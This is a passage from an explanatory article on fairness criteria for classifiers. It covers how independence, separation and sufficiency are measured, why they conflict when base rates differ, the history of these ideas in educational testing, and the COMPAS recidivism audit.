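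Part of that shortfall comes from averaging. The researchers found the largest difference in each of ten test samples and then took the mean. For selection rates, the full comparison in any one sample must equal the largest of the yes-or-no gaps. But the outcome with the largest gap changes from sample to sample, so the full comparison averages 48 points while no single yes-or-no gap averages more than 41. The two counterexamples above are therefore better evidence against the shortcut than the size of the measured difference.

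### Turning a criterion into a number

To measure how badly a criterion fails, Orgad and colleagues use this method, illustrated here for separation:

1. Take the distribution of the model's predictions for one group with one true label, such as female teachers.
2. Take the same distribution for everyone with that label, in this case all teachers.
3. Calculate a distance between the two distributions.
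4. Repeat for every group and label, and add up the distances.

Independence uses the same comparison but leaves out the true labels. Sufficiency swaps the roles of the true label and the prediction, so the first distribution might be the true occupations of women whom the model classifies as teachers.

Distance is often measured with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over every outcome r, of P(r) × log(P(r) / Q(r)). It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The *fairness_metrics* code in AllenNLP, an open-source library for language processing, calculates it for all three criteria. Orgad and colleagues used that code for independence and separation.

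The CV filter from the worked example selects 50% of group A, 32% of group B and 41% of all applicants. The KL divergences from the overall distribution are 0.024 bits for group A and 0.025 for group B, which add up to an independence score of 0.049. When the groups are the same size, the average of the two divergences is the mutual information from the section on independence. The separation score is zero because the error rates are equal. The sufficiency score of 0.22 is the sum of four distances, one for each group among the people who pass and among those who fail.

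The filter's sufficiency and independence scores are not directly comparable because the sufficiency score has twice as many terms, so a score four or five times as high does not mean the violation is four or five times as bad. The mismatch grows with the number of classes. With two genders and 28 occupations, separation and sufficiency each add up 56 distances, while independence adds up two. An occupation with a few dozen people in the test set also counts as much as one with thousands.

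The independence score also depends on the size of each group, because it compares each group with everyone. If group A made up 90% of applicants and the selection rates stayed at 50% and 32%, the overall rate would be 48.2%, very close to group A's rate and much further from group B's. The independence score would rise from 0.049 to 0.079, but the gap would still be 18 points. Comparing the two groups directly avoids this problem.

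Some terms may be undefined. If the model never labels a man a dietitian, there is no distribution of true occupations for men with that label, and AllenNLP returns "not a number". Orgad and colleagues ran into missing predictions of this kind and switched to the Wasserstein distance for sufficiency. This measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It requires a distance between labels, which is natural for exam grades but not for occupations. Their ordinary model scored 0.009 on independence, 0.33 on separation and 9.5 on sufficiency. These scores do not show which criterion it violated most, because they involve different distances and numbers of terms.

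Other researchers use the largest difference instead of a sum. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) scores independence by the largest deviation of any group's rate from the overall rate, which is 9 points for the CV filter. *Biased Heritage* (2025), a study of facial expression recognition, takes the largest difference between groups for each class and averages over classes, which gives 18 points for the same filter. A reader who saw "demographic parity: 0.09" in one paper and "demographic parity: 0.18" in another could easily think the second classifier was twice as unfair.

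### One model, three test sets

These scores can change a great deal even when the model stays the same. Orgad and Belinkov trained a RoBERTa model to predict occupations from biographies and evaluated it on three versions of the test set. The first kept the original mix, in which 91% of nurses and 15% of surgeons are women. They balanced the other two so that every occupation had equal numbers of men and women, one by repeating biographies of the less common gender (oversampling) and the other by discarding biographies of the more common gender (subsampling).

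| Metric | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, correlation with share of women | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR gap, sum | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| FPR gap, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| FPR gap, sum | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision gap, sum | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
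| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

TPRs hardly move because each is a rate within one group, such as female nurses, regardless of the group's size. Precision does depend on that size. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, and wrongly labels 2% of other women and 0.5% of other men as nurses. If each gender has 1,000 people who aren't nurses, the model produces 20 false positives among women and 5 among men.

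| Test set | Female nurses | Male nurses | Precision, women | Precision, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 20 | 90% | 76% | +14 points |
| Oversampled | 200 | 200 | 90% | 97% | −7 points |
| Subsampled | 20 | 20 | 47% | 76% | −29 points |

In the original mix, the model is more likely to label a woman a nurse, but so many women are nurses that this label is usually correct. Balancing removes that advantage but leaves the extra false positives. The same happens in reverse for mostly male occupations, so the correlation between the precision gap and the share of women changes sign.

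Sufficiency also concerns the true labels of people with the same prediction, so it too is sensitive to the mix. Oversampling and subsampling affect it differently because they change the relative sizes of the occupations. Oversampling makes lopsided occupations such as nursing more common, while subsampling makes them rare, so that false positives make up more of the people predicted to be in them.

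The independence score falls because the two genders have the same mix of occupations once each occupation has as many women as men. A perfect classifier would then satisfy independence.

The tenfold fall in the separation score is harder to explain, since separation, like TPR, compares people with the same true label. Some of the fall occurs because the score compares each gender with everyone who has that label. When 9% of nurses are men, the distribution for all nurses is close to the women's and far from the men's, and balancing moves it to the middle. But if each gender's own rates stay fixed, this shift changes a KL score by less than a factor of three, even for dietitians, the most imbalanced occupation at 93% women. Something else in the calculation must also have changed.

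The sufficiency figures are open to a similar doubt. Orgad and Belinkov describe all three scores as KL divergences, but 9.15 is close to the 9.45 that Orgad and colleagues got from the Wasserstein distance on a subsampled test set. If the subsampled score also uses Wasserstein, it isn't comparable with 1.94 or 0.74. The two papers' precision results also differ. For an ordinarily trained RoBERTa model on a subsampled test set, the earlier paper reports a correlation of +0.40 and a sum of 0.015, while the later one reports −0.89 and 3.69. Since the sums of TPR gaps are almost identical, at 2.39 and 2.38, the papers probably use different calculations for precision. The arithmetic supports the change of sign well, but the exact sizes of the sufficiency scores are less reliable.

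Orgad and Belinkov conclude that balanced test sets are preferable because a test set should be as unbiased as possible. This is reasonable advice for comparing models under fixed conditions, but poor advice for finding out how a system will affect people, because the population it is used on isn't balanced. A recruiter using the model in the nursing example would find that 90% of the women and 76% of the men labeled as nurses were nurses. An evaluation on the subsampled test set would lead the recruiter to distrust the women's labels, even though the men's are more often wrong.

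A test set can also be balanced in more than one way. Oversampling and subsampling both equalize the genders within each occupation, but the precision gap in the example is four times as large under one as under the other. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) found that gaps in TPR and precision are more sensitive to the relative sizes of the classes than gaps in accuracy are, and subsampling changes those sizes drastically. Subsampling also discards data. A test set with a quarter of the 1,406 rappers' biographies would have about 350, of which about 34 describe women, so subsampling it would leave only about 34 rappers of each gender.

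It is better to publish the full table of true against predicted labels for each gender, measured on the original mix. Readers can then reweight it to any mix, including a balanced one.

### A common form for the metrics

Many of these choices recur in the literature under different names. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing and found 26 metrics that compared a model's task performance across groups. They showed that 22 of the 26 are versions of three general metrics.

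| General metric | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Each group with each other group | Difference in TPR between women and men |
| Background comparison | Each group with a reference set | Each group's FPR against the overall FPR |
| Multi-group comparison | All groups at once | Highest group score minus the lowest |

Each general metric has two adjustable parts: a scoring function φ, which summarizes how the model does on a set of examples, and a comparison function d, which turns the scores into one number. The pairwise metric, for instance, is

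(1/N) × the sum, over every pair of groups i and j, of d(φ(group i), φ(group j)),

where N is usually the number of pairs. With TPR as φ and the absolute difference as d, this is the TPR gap. The KL scores from the previous sections fit the background form, with everyone as the reference set.

The choice of φ matters most, because it determines what kind of unfairness the metric can detect. Czarnowska and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers on template sentences that mentioned different identities. For sentences about cisgender people, a metric using false negative rates showed a marked bias and one using false positive rates showed none. Metrics that use the model's probabilities instead of its final labels detect smaller differences, such as a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 in the probability of "positive", which leaves the label unchanged. The researchers recommend reporting at least one metric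 of each kind.

They also found that some widely used metrics do not divide by the number of groups. Two popular ones add up the differences between each group's error rate and the overall rate, so a researcher who studies more identities will report more bias. Dividing by the number of groups fixes this, but an average can hide serious harm to one small group. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore advise publishing the results for each group.

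This framework doesn't solve the problem of handling many classes. For metrics that use predicted labels, Czarnowska and colleagues treat each class separately against the rest, so the four-occupation model above would still appear fair.

### Swapping the gender words

Each of the three general metrics has a second version that compares different wordings of the same text instead of texts about different people. An evaluator takes a biography, changes "she" to "he" and "Ms" to "Mr", and checks whether the prediction changes. The audit of language models that varied only the names of job applicants worked similarly. The result of such a test depends on what the model would have predicted for a text that isn't in the data, so it can't be calculated from the joint distribution of group, true label and prediction. Two models could have identical observed gaps and satisfy the same criteria, yet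 respond quite differently to swapped words.

*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) compared observed and word-swap gaps in TPR on the biography dataset, using the language models BERT and ALBERT. The word-swap gap was closer to zero for nearly every occupation, and the two gaps had opposite signs in seven occupations. Here are three of those seven, with each gap calculated as the TPR for women minus the TPR for men.

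| Occupation | Observed TPR gap | Word-swap TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| DJ | −11.5 points | +0.8 points |
| Physician | +10.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Pastor | +1.3 points | −8.8 points |

The model recognized female pastors slightly more often than male ones, but it recognized fewer pastors when the same biographies were written with female words instead of male ones. Presumably the women's biographies differed in other ways that made them easier to classify, which hid the effect of the gendered words. For DJs, the gendered words barely mattered, so the large observed gap must come from other differences between men's and women's biographies.

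A classifier can therefore have no word-swap gap and still have a large observed gap. Chen and colleagues showed this with a simple model that gives each word a weight. When they set the weights of the listed gender words to zero, the word-swap gap disappeared in every occupation by construction, but most occupations still had an observed gap. They also tried adding copies of the training biographies with the gender words swapped. This reduced ALBERT's typical word-swap gap from 2.6 to 0.2 points, but its observed gap only from 7.9 to 7.3.

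The two approaches also gave conflicting results for online comments. BERT labelled comments about women as toxic 2.8 percentage points less often than comments about men, but swapping male words for female ones made a toxic label 0.9 points more likely. The observed gap mostly reflects differences in the comments themselves. Human annotators marked 10% of the comments about women and 12% of those about men as toxic in the training data, which had a similar make-up to the test data, so a perfect classifier would also show a gap of about 2 points in the same direction. An auditor who looked only at selection rates might conclude that the model favoured comments about women, although mentioning a woman made a toxic label slightly more likely.

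Swapping gendered words tests well whether a model's predictions depend on those words, but it misses every other sign of gender. A biography that mentions a women's college or a fraternity still mentions it after the pronouns are swapped, and may no longer make sense. It makes little difference to a qualified woman whether a CV filter rejected her because of the word "she" or because of the name of her college, and only the observed gap includes both effects.

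## Which criteria cannot hold together, and why

The CV filter from the worked example has the same TPR and FPR in both groups, but different selection rates and precision. No filter could equalize all four while half of group A and only a fifth of group B are qualified. When base rates differ, any two of the three criteria conflict except in special cases, which differ for each pair.

### Independence and separation

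The people a classifier selects are either truly positive or truly negative, so a group's selection rate is

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

To compare the groups, subtract B's rate from A's:

selection gap = p_A × TPR_A + (1 − p_A) × FPR_A − p_B × TPR_B − (1 − p_B) × FPR_B.

Now subtract and add p_A × TPR_B + (1 − p_A) × FPR_B, which changes nothing, and collect terms:

selection gap = p_A × TPR gap + (1 − p_A) × FPR gap + (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B).

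Under separation the TPR and FPR gaps are zero, which leaves only the last term. For the CV filter this is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points, which is the difference between its selection rates of 50% and 32%. For independence to hold as well, the last term must be zero. This requires either equal base rates or a TPR equal to the FPR, which means the classifier passes unqualified people as often as qualified ones. For example, if a bank approves loans by a lottery that gives every applicant a 30% chance, its selection rate, TPR and FPR are all 30% in every group.

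A useful classifier can still equalize selection rates if unequal error rates cancel the last term. In an example from Bargh and colleagues, an invented mortgage bank selects 30% of both experienced and young workers. The higher FPR for young workers contributes −10.4 points to the selection gap (experienced minus young), and the difference in base rates contributes +10.4.

Bargh and colleagues also give a geometric version of the proof. On a plot of TPR against FPR, all classifiers that select a share q of a group lie on a straight line with slope −(1 − p)/p through the point where both rates equal q. The slope is −1 for group A and −4 for group B, so if the two groups have the same selection rate, their lines cross only at that point. The groups can therefore have equal error rates only there, on the diagonal, where the classifier does no better than chance.

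The result extends to scores because the identity applies at every threshold. If a score satisfies both criteria and base rates differ, TPR equals FPR at each threshold, so the score contains no information about the label.

### Independence and sufficiency

Sufficiency and independence cannot both hold when base rates differ between groups. Under sufficiency, people with the same score are equally likely to be truly positive in every group. A group's base rate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the share of its members with each score. Under independence, those shares are also the same in every group, so if both criteria hold, the base rates must be equal.

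The lender's gold, silver and bronze applicants repay 90%, 70% and 40% of the time in both groups. If each group is 20% gold, 50% silver and 30% bronze, 65% of each group repays. If the groups' overall repayment rates differ, either the mix of grades differs or at least one grade has a different repayment rate in each group.

When base rates differ between groups, even a perfect score violates independence, because it selects each group at its base rate. Giving everyone the same score satisfies independence but violates sufficiency, because each group's share of positives at that score equals its base rate.

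Equal precision is only half of sufficiency, and it can hold alongside equal selection rates. For example, a stricter CV filter could pass 200 people from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, qualified | 160 | 160 |
| Pass, unqualified | 40 | 40 |
| Fail, qualified | 340 | 40 |
| Fail, unqualified | 460 | 760 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Negative predictive value | 57.5% | 95% |
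| TPR | 32% | 80% |

The difference in base rates is all among the people the filter rejects, and qualified applicants in group A bear the cost.

### Separation and sufficiency

Precision determines how many false positives there are for each true positive:

FP = TP × (1 − precision) / precision.

In a group of n people, TP is n × p × TPR and FP is n × (1 − p) × FPR. Substituting these and dividing by n × (1 − p) gives an identity that Chouldechova used to explain the unequal error rates of COMPAS:

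FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

For the original CV filter, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 in group A and 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 in group B, or 20% in both. Group B's lower precision exactly offsets its lower base rate.

By Bayes' theorem, passing the filter multiplies the odds that someone is qualified by TPR/FPR, which is 4 in both groups. Because the groups start from different odds, passing raises them from 1:1 to 4:1 in group A but from 1:4 to 1:1 in group B.

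Suppose the employer improves the filter for group B until its precision is also 80%, while its TPR stays at 80%. Group B's FPR falls to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, compared with 20% in group A. Unqualified applicants in group A are then four times as likely to get an interview as those in group B. The employer could not have kept group B's FPR at 20%, because at 80% precision that would require a TPR of 320%.

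If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ unless the right-hand side of the identity is zero, which requires a classifier with no true positives or no false positives. For example, a filter that passes 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else has 100% precision and equal error rates in both groups.

Even that filter violates sufficiency, since 83% of the people it rejects in group A are unqualified, compared with 95% in group B. Requiring equal negative predictive value as well as equal precision can exclude an entire group. In group A, the original filter has a value of 80% for both, so 80% of the people it passes and 20% of those it rejects are qualified. If the same were true in group B, its base rate would be an average of 80% and 20%, weighted by the shares of people passed and rejected. Group B's base rate is 20%,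 so the filter would have to reject everyone in the group.

### Equal average scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar conflict for scores calibrated by group. Their theorem replaces separation with a weaker condition, that truly positive people have the same average score in both groups and that truly negative people do too. If every truly positive person in group A scores 0.7, while half of those in group B score 0.5 and half score 0.9, the averages match but separation fails.

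The proof has four steps:

1. Let y be the average score of truly positive people and x the average score of truly negative people. By assumption, both are the same in each group.
2. In a calibrated score, ten people with a score of 0.7 include seven positives on average. Adding up over all scores, a group's average score equals its base rate p.
3. The average score is also p × y + (1 − p) × x. Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).
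4. With base rates of 50% and 20%, x must equal both 1 − y and a quarter of 1 − y. Both must then be zero, so x = 0 and y = 1. The same argument works for any two different base rates.

Since scores lie between 0 and 1, an average of 1 among truly positive people means they all score 1, and an average of 0 among truly negative people means they all score 0, so the score is a perfect predictor.

This also proves the general conflict between separation and sufficiency. The relabelling described earlier makes any score that satisfies sufficiency calibrated by group, and it preserves separation. A score can therefore satisfy both criteria only if it is perfect after relabelling. This includes a classifier that is always wrong, because swapping its answers makes it perfect.

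Kleinberg and colleagues assume that whoever assigns the scores already knows the exact share of positives for every combination of features, so more data about the same features would not remove the conflict. Replacing the algorithm with a human judge wouldn't either, because the theorem doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

### When the conflicts disappear

The exceptions are as follows. All rows but the first assume that base rates differ.

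| | Independence and separation | Independence and sufficiency | Separation and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Perfect prediction | Conflict | Conflict | Compatible |
| Useless score, such as a lottery | Compatible | Conflict | Conflict |
| Three or more true labels | Sometimes compatible | Conflict | Conflict if every combination of group, label and score occurs |

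Equal base rates make the criteria compatible but don't guarantee that a classifier satisfies them, as the example of infra-marginality showed.

The exception for three or more labels arises from cancellation. Suppose a filter passes 20% of weak applicants, 50% of adequate ones and 80% of strong ones, whatever their group.

| | Weak | Adequate | Strong | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
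| Group B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% |

The filter is informative and satisfies both independence and separation, although the groups have different mixes of ability. Group B's extra weak applicants lower its selection rate by as much as its extra strong ones raise it. This can't happen with two labels, because a group with a larger share of qualified people has a smaller share of unqualified ones, and a useful filter passes qualified people more often, so that group would have a higher selection rate.

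Separation and sufficiency can also hold together if sufficiency applies to a score and separation applies to the decisions based on it. Suppose the employer turns the original CV filter's answers into probabilities. In group A, people who pass get a score of 80% and people who fail get 20%. In group B, the scores are 50% and about 6%. Each score matches the actual share of qualified people among those who receive it, so the score is calibrated by group and satisfies sufficiency. A single cut-off of 40% reproduces the filter's decisions, which satisfy separation because their error rates are equal across the groups.

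This arrangement is useful to recruiters who see the scores, but those who see only who passed still face the precision gap. A single cut-off happens to be enough in this example, but the employer would usually need separate cut-offs or some randomization, as in the method of Hardt and colleagues.

### Educational testing, 1966 to 1976

Researchers first found these conflicts in tests for schools and jobs. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this research to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether such tests discriminated.

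In 1966 T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased if a single regression line, fitted to everyone, consistently predicts results that are too high or too low for one group. This is close to sufficiency, since an unbiased test must predict the same result from the same score in each group. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

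Thorndike suggested a different standard in 1971: the numbers selected from each group should be proportional to the numbers who would succeed. By this standard the CV filter favors group B, because it passes 500 people in group A, where 500 are qualified, and 320 in group B, where 200 are. Thorndike recognized that fairness based on individual predictions and fairness based on group outcomes "will always be in conflict".

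Darlington proved a version of this in the same year, using correlations. Here ρ_AY is the correlation between group and true label, and ρ_RY is the correlation between score and true label. Each definition of fairness requires a particular correlation between group and score.

| Definition | Required correlation between group and score | If ρ_AY = 0.2 and ρ_RY = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's (similar to sufficiency) | ρ_AY / ρ_RY | 0.4 |
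| Thorndike's | ρ_AY | 0.2 |
| Similar to separation | ρ_AY × ρ_RY | 0.1 |
| Similar to independence | 0 | 0 |

The first three agree only if the test predicts perfectly (ρ_RY = 1) or group and label are uncorrelated (ρ_AY = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. The table also reproduces the exceptions for independence, which agrees with the definition similar to separation if the test is useless (ρ_RY = 0), but with Cleary's only if ρ_AY is zero. A poor test may be unable to satisfy Cleary's definition. If ρ_RY were 0.1, the required correlation would be 2, and correlations can't exceed 1.

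Darlington's proof is less general than the modern ones because correlations measure only linear relationships. Criteria based on correlations match the modern criteria exactly when all the variables have a joint normal distribution, and a variable recording which of two groups someone belongs to can't be normal. Darlington noted that Thorndike's definition lies midway between Cleary's and the one similar to separation, but warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

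Cole's *Bias in Selection* (1973) compared six definitions and found that they often lead to different conclusions about whether a selection procedure is biased. One of the six was Cole's new "equal opportunity model", which requires applicants who would succeed to have the same chance of selection in each group. This is equal TPR, which Hardt and colleagues proposed for machine learning 43 years later. Cole objected that selecting people by their predicted performance, as Cleary's definition implies, sets a relatively higher bar for a group whose performance the test predicts poorly.

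Linn described equal precision in the same year, without advocating it. In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered equal TPR together with equal FPR, and equal precision together with equal negative predictive value. They rejected both combinations as too rarely achievable, partly because they believed that equal error rates require equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that they don't, and the CV filter is a counterexample.

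Research on such definitions largely stopped after 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to it being unclear when to prefer one definition over another. Test designers did keep a related method, which applies separation to a single question. They check whether people of equal ability are equally likely to answer the question correctly in every group.

### Why no finite checklist is enough

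Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite list of satisfied criteria can guarantee that a model treats groups alike. For example, suppose an auditor compares selection rates at cut-offs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and finds no gaps. Group A's scores between 40 and 60 could all be 45, and group B's could all be 55. A cut-off of 50 would then select everyone in this range from group B and nobody from group A. The auditor can add 50 to the list, but the two groups' scores could still differ between 40 and 50.

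The general proof covers any criterion that compares the groups' averages of some function of people's features. For equal selection rates, the function is 1 if the classifier selects the person and 0 if it doesn't. Smola and Smola represent the difference between the groups' feature distributions as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion holds when its direction is at right angles to the arrow. If the distributions differ and every criterion an auditor checks holds, the criterion that points along the arrow is one the auditor hasn't checked, and it fails.

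The classic conflicts reappear when an auditor checks each criterion in full. Across groups, independence requires comparing selection rates at every cut-off, separation requires comparing TPR and FPR at every cut-off, and sufficiency requires comparing the share of positives at every score. A score can pass any one of these checks, but when base rates differ, it can pass two only if it is useless or perfect.

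Smola and Smola also show how the conflict between calibration and separation tightens as the list grows. If a calibrated score satisfies the m most informative criteria for separation within each true class, then

average distance between score and true label ≤ 1 / (√(m + 1) × |p_A − p_B|).

As m increases, the right-hand side approaches zero, so the score must approach perfection. But the bound is loose. With base rates of 50% and 20%, it guarantees an average distance below 0.1 only when each class has more than 1,100 criteria.

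A more practical result comes from extending the selection-gap identity to whole distributions. For a yes-or-no classifier, if all gaps are absolute values, it becomes

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (selection gap + larger of the TPR and FPR gaps) / |p_A − p_B|

in each group. The CV filter is exactly at this limit, since 18/30 is 60%. To halve its selection gap without creating gaps in error rates, the employer would have to halve the difference between TPR and FPR, for instance by rejecting a random half of the people who pass. The TPR would fall to 40% and the FPR to 10%. The same reasoning shows that developers can't transform the features so that every classifier built on them satisfies both independence and separation, unless the new features are useless for predicting the label.

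The checklist theorem goes beyond the classic conflicts because it also applies when base rates are equal. But it assumes that the features or scores can take infinitely many values. If they can take only d values, d − 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough to show that two groups have the same distribution. A yes-or-no decision has only two values, so the theorem is no reason to doubt an audit that claims only independence or separation for one such decision.

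It also sets a very demanding standard, because certifying fairness requires showing that the groups' features have identical distributions. If a lender's data include height, and the men who apply are taller on average than the women, the data fail a criterion that compares average height, though few people would call that difference unfair. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

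Their claim that unfairness originates in the data and not in the algorithm is harder to accept. They are right that if the groups' features had identical distributions, an algorithm that ignored group would satisfy every criterion of this kind. But when the features differ, the choice of algorithm affects how large the gaps are. For example, Shen and colleagues used a fairness penalty to narrow the TPR gap between dialects.

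## How severe the conflict is in real data

The impossibility proofs rule out exact equality, but how far apart the groups' rates have to be depends on how different the base rates are, how well the classifier predicts and where its users set the threshold. The most studied case is COMPAS, a score that Northpointe sold to US courts for predicting whether defendants will reoffend.

### The COMPAS audit

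ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) reports a test of the score in Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly use it to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 and above, which COMPAS calls medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their final sample of 7,214 defendants included 3,696 Black and 2,454 white people.

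| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (1 − TPR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to be labeled low risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

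Northpointe replied that COMPAS should be judged by predictive parity, which it roughly satisfied. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued for calibration instead and found that COMPAS satisfied it. ProPublica's own counts largely support them. The precision gap is only 4 points, and among people labeled low-risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. If anything, each label slightly understated the recorded risk of Black defendants.

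The defense doesn't hold for gender. Among people with high scores, 61% of men and 48% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Northpointe also accused the reporters of ignoring base rates, which ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denies. Using a regression that adjusted for age, gender, prior crimes and whether the person later reoffended, the reporters still found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if Black defendants reoffend more often than white defendants of the same age, gender and record, a calibrated score that reflects this difference will be higher for them, even among people who do not reoffend.

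Chouldechova's identity from the previous section reconciles the two sides. Among the 6,150 defendants, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Precision was roughly equal for the two groups, so their false positive rates and false negative rates could not both have been equal.

### The cut-off and the data

Some critics said the reporters should have counted only scores of 8 and above as predictions of reoffending. The gaps persist at that cut-off, where ProPublica found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk. A higher cut-off also fits poorly with the usual view of how harmful each type of error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Even at 2.6, it is worth flagging anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1/3.6,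 or 28%, which is slightly below the average reoffending rate among defendants labelled low risk.

More seriously, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had dropped non-reoffenders with less than two years of follow-up but kept reoffenders who were screened just as late. This raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects FPR and TPR, but it inflates precision. If it inflated the number of reoffenders by the same proportion in both groups, the correct precision would be about 54% for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants, with base rates of 42% and 31%. The conflict would remain, but nearly half of the people with a higher-risk label would not have reoffended.

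The reporters also estimated that they had matched 3.75% of defendants to the wrong records. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, which is a problem for both sides because precision and error rates both depend on arrest data.

### What the theorem does not excuse

Different base rates explain part of the gap in FPR. The odds of reoffending were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. If precision and TPR had been the same for both groups, the FPR for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times that for white defendants. The actual FPR ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS had a higher TPR for Black defendants.

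The theorem also does not imply that equal precision should take priority. Broward County could have used the method of Hardt and colleagues to equalize error rates instead. It would have randomly moved about one in seven of the Black defendants labeled higher risk to low risk, and one in five of the white defendants labeled low risk to higher risk.

| | Black, original | White, original | Black, adjusted | White, adjusted |
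|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share labeled higher risk | 59% | 35% | 50% | 47% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 38% | 38% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 38% | 38% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | 63% | 51% |
| Reoffending rate among low risk | 35% | 29% | 40% | 29% |

This random relabeling removes gaps of about 20 points in both error rates but widens the precision gap from 4 points to 12. Accuracy falls from 64% to 62% for Black defendants and from 67% to 62% for white defendants. Separate cut-offs on the ten-point score would do at least as well, and probably better.

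The harm from unequal error rates depends on how judges use the labels. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with a higher-risk label a longer penalty. If that means 30 more days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who would not, which is 30 days times the FPR gap. If a higher-risk label instead brings help, such as drug treatment, people who would reoffend but are labeled lower-risk lose out.

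These gaps also appear among people without long records. In an earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova found that among defendants charged with misdemeanors, the least serious offenses, the FPR was still higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with a similar number of prior offenses. Equalizing the overall rates could leave such gaps in place.

### Calibration with one equal error rate

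A developer who insists on calibration can still equalize one error rate. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows when this is possible and what is lost by doing it. The paper measures errors in the scores themselves, before applying a threshold. The generalized false positive rate is the average score among truly negative people, and the generalized false negative rate is the average of 1 − score among truly positive people.

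For a calibrated score, the proof of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem already links these two rates. In a group with base rate p,

generalized false negative rate = (1 − p)/p × generalized FPR.

With base rates of 50% and 20%, the multiplier is 1 in group A and 4 in group B. If both groups have the same generalized FPR, their false negative rates must differ by a factor of four unless the scores are perfect.

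The developer can equalize one rate by taking the group with the lower error and replacing the scores of a random fraction of its members with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because randomly chosen members of a group are positive at the group's base rate. In the following example, the developer equalizes the generalized FPR by replacing the scores of a third of group B.

| | Generalized FPR | Generalized false negative rate |
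|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 10% |
| Group B, before | 5% | 20% |
| Group B, after | 10% | 40% |

The fraction is (10 − 5)/(20 − 5), since giving everyone in group B a score of 20% would produce an FPR of 20%. Closing a 5-point gap in one error rate widens the gap in the other from 10 points to 30, without benefiting anyone in group A.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated solution makes fewer errors than random withholding, provided the original scores were the best available. They found the method troubling, particularly in medicine and criminal justice, because it deliberately ignores what the developer knows about randomly chosen people. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes collecting different amounts of information about the two groups. With the same average amount of information per person, this produced fewer errors in both groups than random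 withholding did. Only developers who control what data they collect can use this approach.

Pleiss and colleagues tried their method on three datasets. When predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, they equalized the generalized false negative rate for men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew. When predicting heart disease, they equalized a weighted sum of the two error rates for middle-aged and older people with little loss of performance, because the two groups' sums were already close.

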